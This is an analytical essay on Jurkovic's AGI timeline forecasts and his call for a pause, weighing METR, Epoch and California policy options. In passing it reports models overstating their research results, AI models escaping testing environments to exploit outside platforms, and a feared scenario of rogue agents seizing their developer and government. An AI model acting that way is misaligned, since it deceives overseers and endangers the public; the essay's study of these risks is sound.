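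Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this evidence could help other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

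Jurkovic works at METR and knows its methods well, but this also means his revised forecast is not an independent check on its report.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of figure matters. In February 2026 Jurkovic's median was about 47 months away. If that forecast assumed the old rate of progress, and progress runs at a constant 1.9 times that rate from then on, the 47 months shrink to about 25. That gives early 2028, close to his new median. A multiplier of 1.4 gives late 2028, and 1.1 gives the summer of 2029. The report's main figure can therefore account for nearly the whole revision, but only if it is about right and progress towards AGI has sped up as much as progress on benchmarks. Further acceleration would bring the date closer.

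Jurkovic also relies on Greenblatt's comparison with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which this level of speed-up comes around March 2027. If that comparison is right, reality is several months ahead of a scenario that many people found extreme. That is a reason to take the scenario more seriously, but being ahead at one point doesn't show that its later steps will happen on time.

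### Evidence on the other side

Evidence from October 2026 points towards slower progress. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI development, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His statement makes the October report much weaker evidence against METR's.

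The other finding comes from an experiment in which Epoch AI (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

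Epoch's result can be reconciled with METR's report, because Epoch tested whether AI could do research alone, while METR estimated how much it helped a company full of researchers. A model with poor research ideas can still save a good researcher weeks of coding. Progress could therefore become twice as fast while people remain essential, but that would not be the automation Jurkovic expects in 2027. For predicting when that automation will arrive, Epoch's experiment and METR's own tests of judgment are better evidence than the speed of benchmark progress, and they favour a later date.

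### What does the median leave out?

Jurkovic's new median forecast for AGI is the end of 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Because of that assumption, the forecast doesn't imply a 50% chance of AGI by then overall.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of no slowdown, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%. Someone deciding whether to start a three-year degree needs this overall figure, but a decision about campaigning for a slowdown calls for the conditional figure of 50%, because it describes what happens if nobody succeeds in bringing one about.

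In 2024, Jurkovic's median for superintelligence was mid 2029, allowing for slowdowns and other interruptions. His latest median is perhaps early 2028, assuming no slowdown. The gap between the two dates therefore exaggerates how much his view has changed.

Vasco Grilo, the commenter who had asked for the 2024 date, offered to bet that superintelligence would not arrive by that date. Jurkovic declined "for now" because he was unsure whether people would still be alive after superintelligence, or whether money, property rights and agreements would still mean anything. He also pointed to his own advice against going into debt. In January 2025, Grilo proposed betting $10,000 at even odds on superintelligence by the end of 2029, and offered to move the date in Jurkovic's favour. The thread shows no reply.

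The bet was a poor one for someone with Jurkovic's views, so this doesn't necessarily show a lack of confidence. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about two thirds. If extinction came before the payout, he could collect in only a third of the cases where he was right. At a 50% chance of being right, he would expect to lose about $3,300, or $10,000 × (0.5 − 0.5 × ⅓). He would need to be 75% sure to break even. Predictions about next year's benchmarks are a fairer test of a forecaster with such views, because both sides will probably be alive to see the result.

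### One date or many?

A LessWrong reviewer who disagreed that long timelines were unlikely still called the post "fairly sane & sober", given its premise. Judging a conditional plan this way is reasonable, but someone choosing a career also has to decide how much weight to give the premise. *Broad Timelines* and *Enough about AI timelines* both support planning for a range of dates instead of one.

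Suppose Plan S is worth 10 if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and 2 if it arrives later. Plan L, perhaps a long training program, is worth nothing if AGI arrives by then and 6 if it arrives later. If p is the probability of AGI by the end of 2027, S is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and L is worth 6(1 − p). They are equal when 14p = 4, so S is better only when p is above about 29%.

The choice between S and L depends on more than the median. Someone with a median of end 2027 should choose S, which is then worth 6, compared with 3 for L. But two people could both have a median of end 2029 while one gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the other gives it 35%. The first should choose L and the second should choose S. The 34% chance in the slowdown example would also be high enough to choose S, even though AGI would then probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

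Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015) gives two reasons to favour early scenarios even when they are not the most likely. Extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, so the first people to work on it usually achieve the most. More people will also probably work on these risks in future, but they will have time to help only if the danger comes late.

These are good reasons to put more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone warrants, but they hold only if the effort can still achieve something. If three years are too few to change much, S might be worth only 4 in the early case instead of 10, and the probability of the early case needed to justify S rises from 29% to 50%. L may also be worth more than it looks if it trains people who then recruit and train others.

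One person often cannot follow both plans, as a field can by dividing its people between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, therefore considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it fails without a fallback when AGI takes longer. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, but likely enough to prepare for.

When Jurkovic moved his median to the end of 2029, he said that his recommendations still held. That is easier to accept for yearly plans, good health and direct job applications than for a decision to abandon a degree or a slow research project. Someone who followed only his median would have had good reason to drop such a project in December 2024, restart it a year later and drop it again in November 2026.

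## How did the advice change when the horizon shrank to one year?

Jurkovic's 2024 post gave advice on careers, savings and health. The sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, appeared on LessWrong on 13 November 2026. In it, Jurkovic wants above all a drastic slowdown in frontier AI development within 6 to 12 months, which, counted from publication, means between mid-May and mid-November 2027.

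### The argument

Jurkovic expects that, if nobody intervenes, AI will probably automate and speed up much of AI research during 2027, and his median date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. The leading company may then have to solve alignment during takeoff. He argues that in a substantial share of the cases where it fails, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it) within the next 6 to 12 months. He therefore thinks people should mostly set aside work that pays off later than that, which he believes is what most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing.

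How many people should switch depends on how likely this case is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by early 2028, a 60% chance that the leading company then fails to solve alignment, and that an early slowdown is essential in half of those failures. The chance of the case Jurkovic describes is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. That would justify a lot of urgent work, but not moving nearly everyone to it.

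Few people are doing that work now, which strengthens his case. Jurkovic puts the number of full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in California at only 15, so another 15 would double it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, was surprised by that figure.

The first of the three numbers is the most disputed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Using 20% in the calculation above gives 6%, and even that is on the high side, because "before 2029" allows almost a year more than "by early 2028". They still agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense.

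### Three routes to a slowdown

Jurkovic recommends three strategies to nontechnical people, and thinks many technical people should plausibly consider them too.

The first is to persuade the AGI companies to slow down or pause without government involvement. This could be quick, since a few executives can decide it without a vote. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The sequel relies on persuading rivals to pause at the same stage of the race where Jurkovic expected in 2024 that this would be difficult.

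The second is to lobby California for a law or executive order that imposes pacing or a pause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so the state has more power over frontier AI than most national governments.

The third is to lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident occurs in the next six months. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. The incident was presumably one of the recent cases in which AI models escaped a testing environment and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. There have been dozens of these cases, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Häggström reports that Paul Christiano fears a far larger version, in which a swarm of rogue agents takes control of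 the company that built it, copies itself outside the company, and then overthrows the government.

People could disagree about whether an incident is severe enough to meet Jurkovic's condition, since severity has no agreed scale. Still, the condition makes sense as a forecast of when policymakers in Washington would listen. An incident in April 2027 would leave lobbyists about seven months at most, so they would need to have a proposal ready beforehand.

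### What technical people should do

Jurkovic has two priorities for researchers outside the companies. The first is to lay the technical foundations for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. He is probably thinking of verification, since a company is unlikely to stop if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped, and a record of what their chips are doing would help show that. The second priority is to establish evidence of risk. Assessors working inside a company would investigate incidents, misaligned behaviour, loss of control and covert capabilities (presumably what a model can do without anyone noticing).

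Company staff should give these assessors as much access and time as they need. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that rate, one team assessing three companies in turn would need 33 weeks. If it started in mid-November 2026, it would finish in early July 2027, which is within Jurkovic's window but leaves only about four months for anyone to act on the results. Anthropic's redactions point to another problem, since rivals could hardly base a pause on figures that a company is free to remove.

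Jurkovic ranks outside assessment above most other technical work, and he has an interest in that ranking because his employer does such assessments. Readers should know this, though it isn't a reason to dismiss his advice.

He would keep some people working on alignment and control, especially of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does arrive soon. They should also try to make the companies more willing to make sacrifices for safety. The companies could give it more computing power, for example, or accept some loss of performance to keep a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. In 2024 he had called control of those early agents the main reason to do any safety research, but now it is closer to a precaution.

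Mowshowitz supports that lower ranking. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. But a pause is useful mainly because of what people do during it. If most alignment researchers left to campaign for one, fewer people would remain to use the extra time.

### What changed between the two posts

| | December 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
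| A pause | Something a company needs to be ready for if it cannot show that its systems are safe | The main goal, along with aggressive pacing |
| Government | Expected to lock down or nationalise the companies, and in need of advice on doing it well | California should impose a slowdown; the federal government is a target only after a much worse incident |
| Outside researchers | Influence companies a little, then probably become irrelevant | Measure progress and investigate risks from inside the companies |
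| Nontechnical people | Inform the important players and prepare policy | Campaign for a slowdown that starts within 6 to 12 months |

Both posts put the median for AGI at about the end of 2027. The horizon is shorter than in 2024 because two years have passed, not because Jurkovic expects AGI sooner. A pause is partly a way to regain time for the preparation he had hoped people would finish in those years.

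Jurkovic's new advice for nontechnical people follows mostly from the shorter horizon. His old rule was to work only on what has to happen before AGI, and with a year left, that rules out much more. The shorter horizon doesn't explain why he chose California, though. He had expected a federal lockdown by late 2026, but it didn't come, while California's governor ordered work on new safety rules in September.

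Events also explain much of the larger role for outsiders. METR's weeks inside Anthropic showed that a company might let assessors in, at least on its own terms, despite the secrecy Jurkovic had expected.

Mowshowitz thinks many people were late to react to such evidence and should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He questions whether they needed METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. If he is right, some of the urgency comes from Jurkovic's own delay. Jurkovic's median forecast was still the end of 2029 in February, and a campaign that began then would have had nine more months.

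### Can California act in time?

Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would normally start in January 2028, after Jurkovic's window has closed. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in mid-February 2028, and a law halves the pace of progress from the day it takes effect. If the law starts in mid-May 2027, the remaining nine months of progress take eighteen, so superintelligence is delayed by nine months. The delay falls to three months if the law starts in mid-November, and to about six weeks if it starts on 1 January 2028.

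Moses lists four faster options: an urgency clause, a bill tied to the state budget, an executive order, and emergency powers. An urgency clause needs a two-thirds vote, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, while ordinary bills need 21 and 41.

Current state law would not slow developers down. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 813 creates government-approved auditors, but companies don't have to use them, and the criteria for approving them are not due until May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to have an audit.

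However, the politics have moved quickly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, he revived the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). This partly supports Jurkovic's view that incidents make new policies politically possible. Moses now expects a version of the shutdown power to pass even without more campaigning, so extra effort may do more good elsewhere.

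The state published its recommendations on 18 November, five days after the sequel. They include compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to shut models down in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful AI. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urges Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use the powers he already has.

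On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The order would let state agencies start preparing for laws that he thinks could pass within months. This preparation saves time later but doesn't make any company slow down. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom didn't name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on pacing AI development, the closest yet to what Jurkovic wants.

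Newsom would like a special session, which Wolffe says would let the laws take effect immediately. But Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list does not include a cap on automated research, so anyone lobbying for pacing should probably start there.

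The federal government could also be an obstacle. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. Even a legal challenge that eventually failed could take up much of the 12 months if a court suspended the law in the meantime.

### A cap now or a cap in reserve

The state's report proposes a standby power to cap automated AI research once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe, but says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The grassroots campaign behind AI Special Session's *Newsom* wants the cap to start at once, because AI develops faster than government acts and clear evidence of danger may come too late.

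The standby power is more useful on a short timeline than it may sound, because passing a law is the slow part, and once the power exists, the state could use it without another vote. But officials would have to recognise the danger in time. Most of the evidence is inside the companies, so the measurements Jurkovic wants outsiders to make would matter a great deal.

The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a law used that definition, a company could keep a few people involved and avoid the cap while AI did nearly all the work. A trigger based on how much AI speeds up research would be harder to avoid.

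People who want action disagree about which kind. Moses gives high priority to binding safety requirements and thinks the companies might support a well-written law. Raemon, a commenter, replied that the next few models won't be unsafe, and that people need slower training and a later takeoff. Raemon expected safety requirements to be "more like a speedbump than a real delay". Raemon has the better argument for Jurkovic's purpose, because a model could pass every test and still help its developer build a dangerous successor.

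The campaign in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) relies on public pressure. It aims to have Californians make that many calls to their state representatives by 1 May 2027, a number taken from a model of messaging campaigns and the state's population. The schedule starts with 50 calls by 1 December and leaves about 59% of the total for April. The target is far more precise than the evidence can support, and a law passed after such a late surge would still need one of the faster procedures. But the calls take little effort, and legislators may respond well before the count reaches 10,000.

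### Is it too early to pause?

Patel's page quotes an objection from the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause with little public support might end before anyone had used it well, and a second one could be harder to win. The objection applies less to pacing, because people would keep seeing what new models can do while researchers had more time. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, by contrast, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

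Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Campaigners who predict that catastrophe will come within a year may lose their audience if it doesn't. A standby power would be just as useful in 2029 if their timing proved wrong.

China is a harder problem for all three routes. Chinese models trailed by only about half a year in the British cyber tests. If the gap is similar in other areas, an American slowdown much longer than that could give China the lead unless China slowed down too. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is necessary. Neither California nor the companies can sign a treaty, and Jurkovic advises lobbying the federal government only after a disaster.
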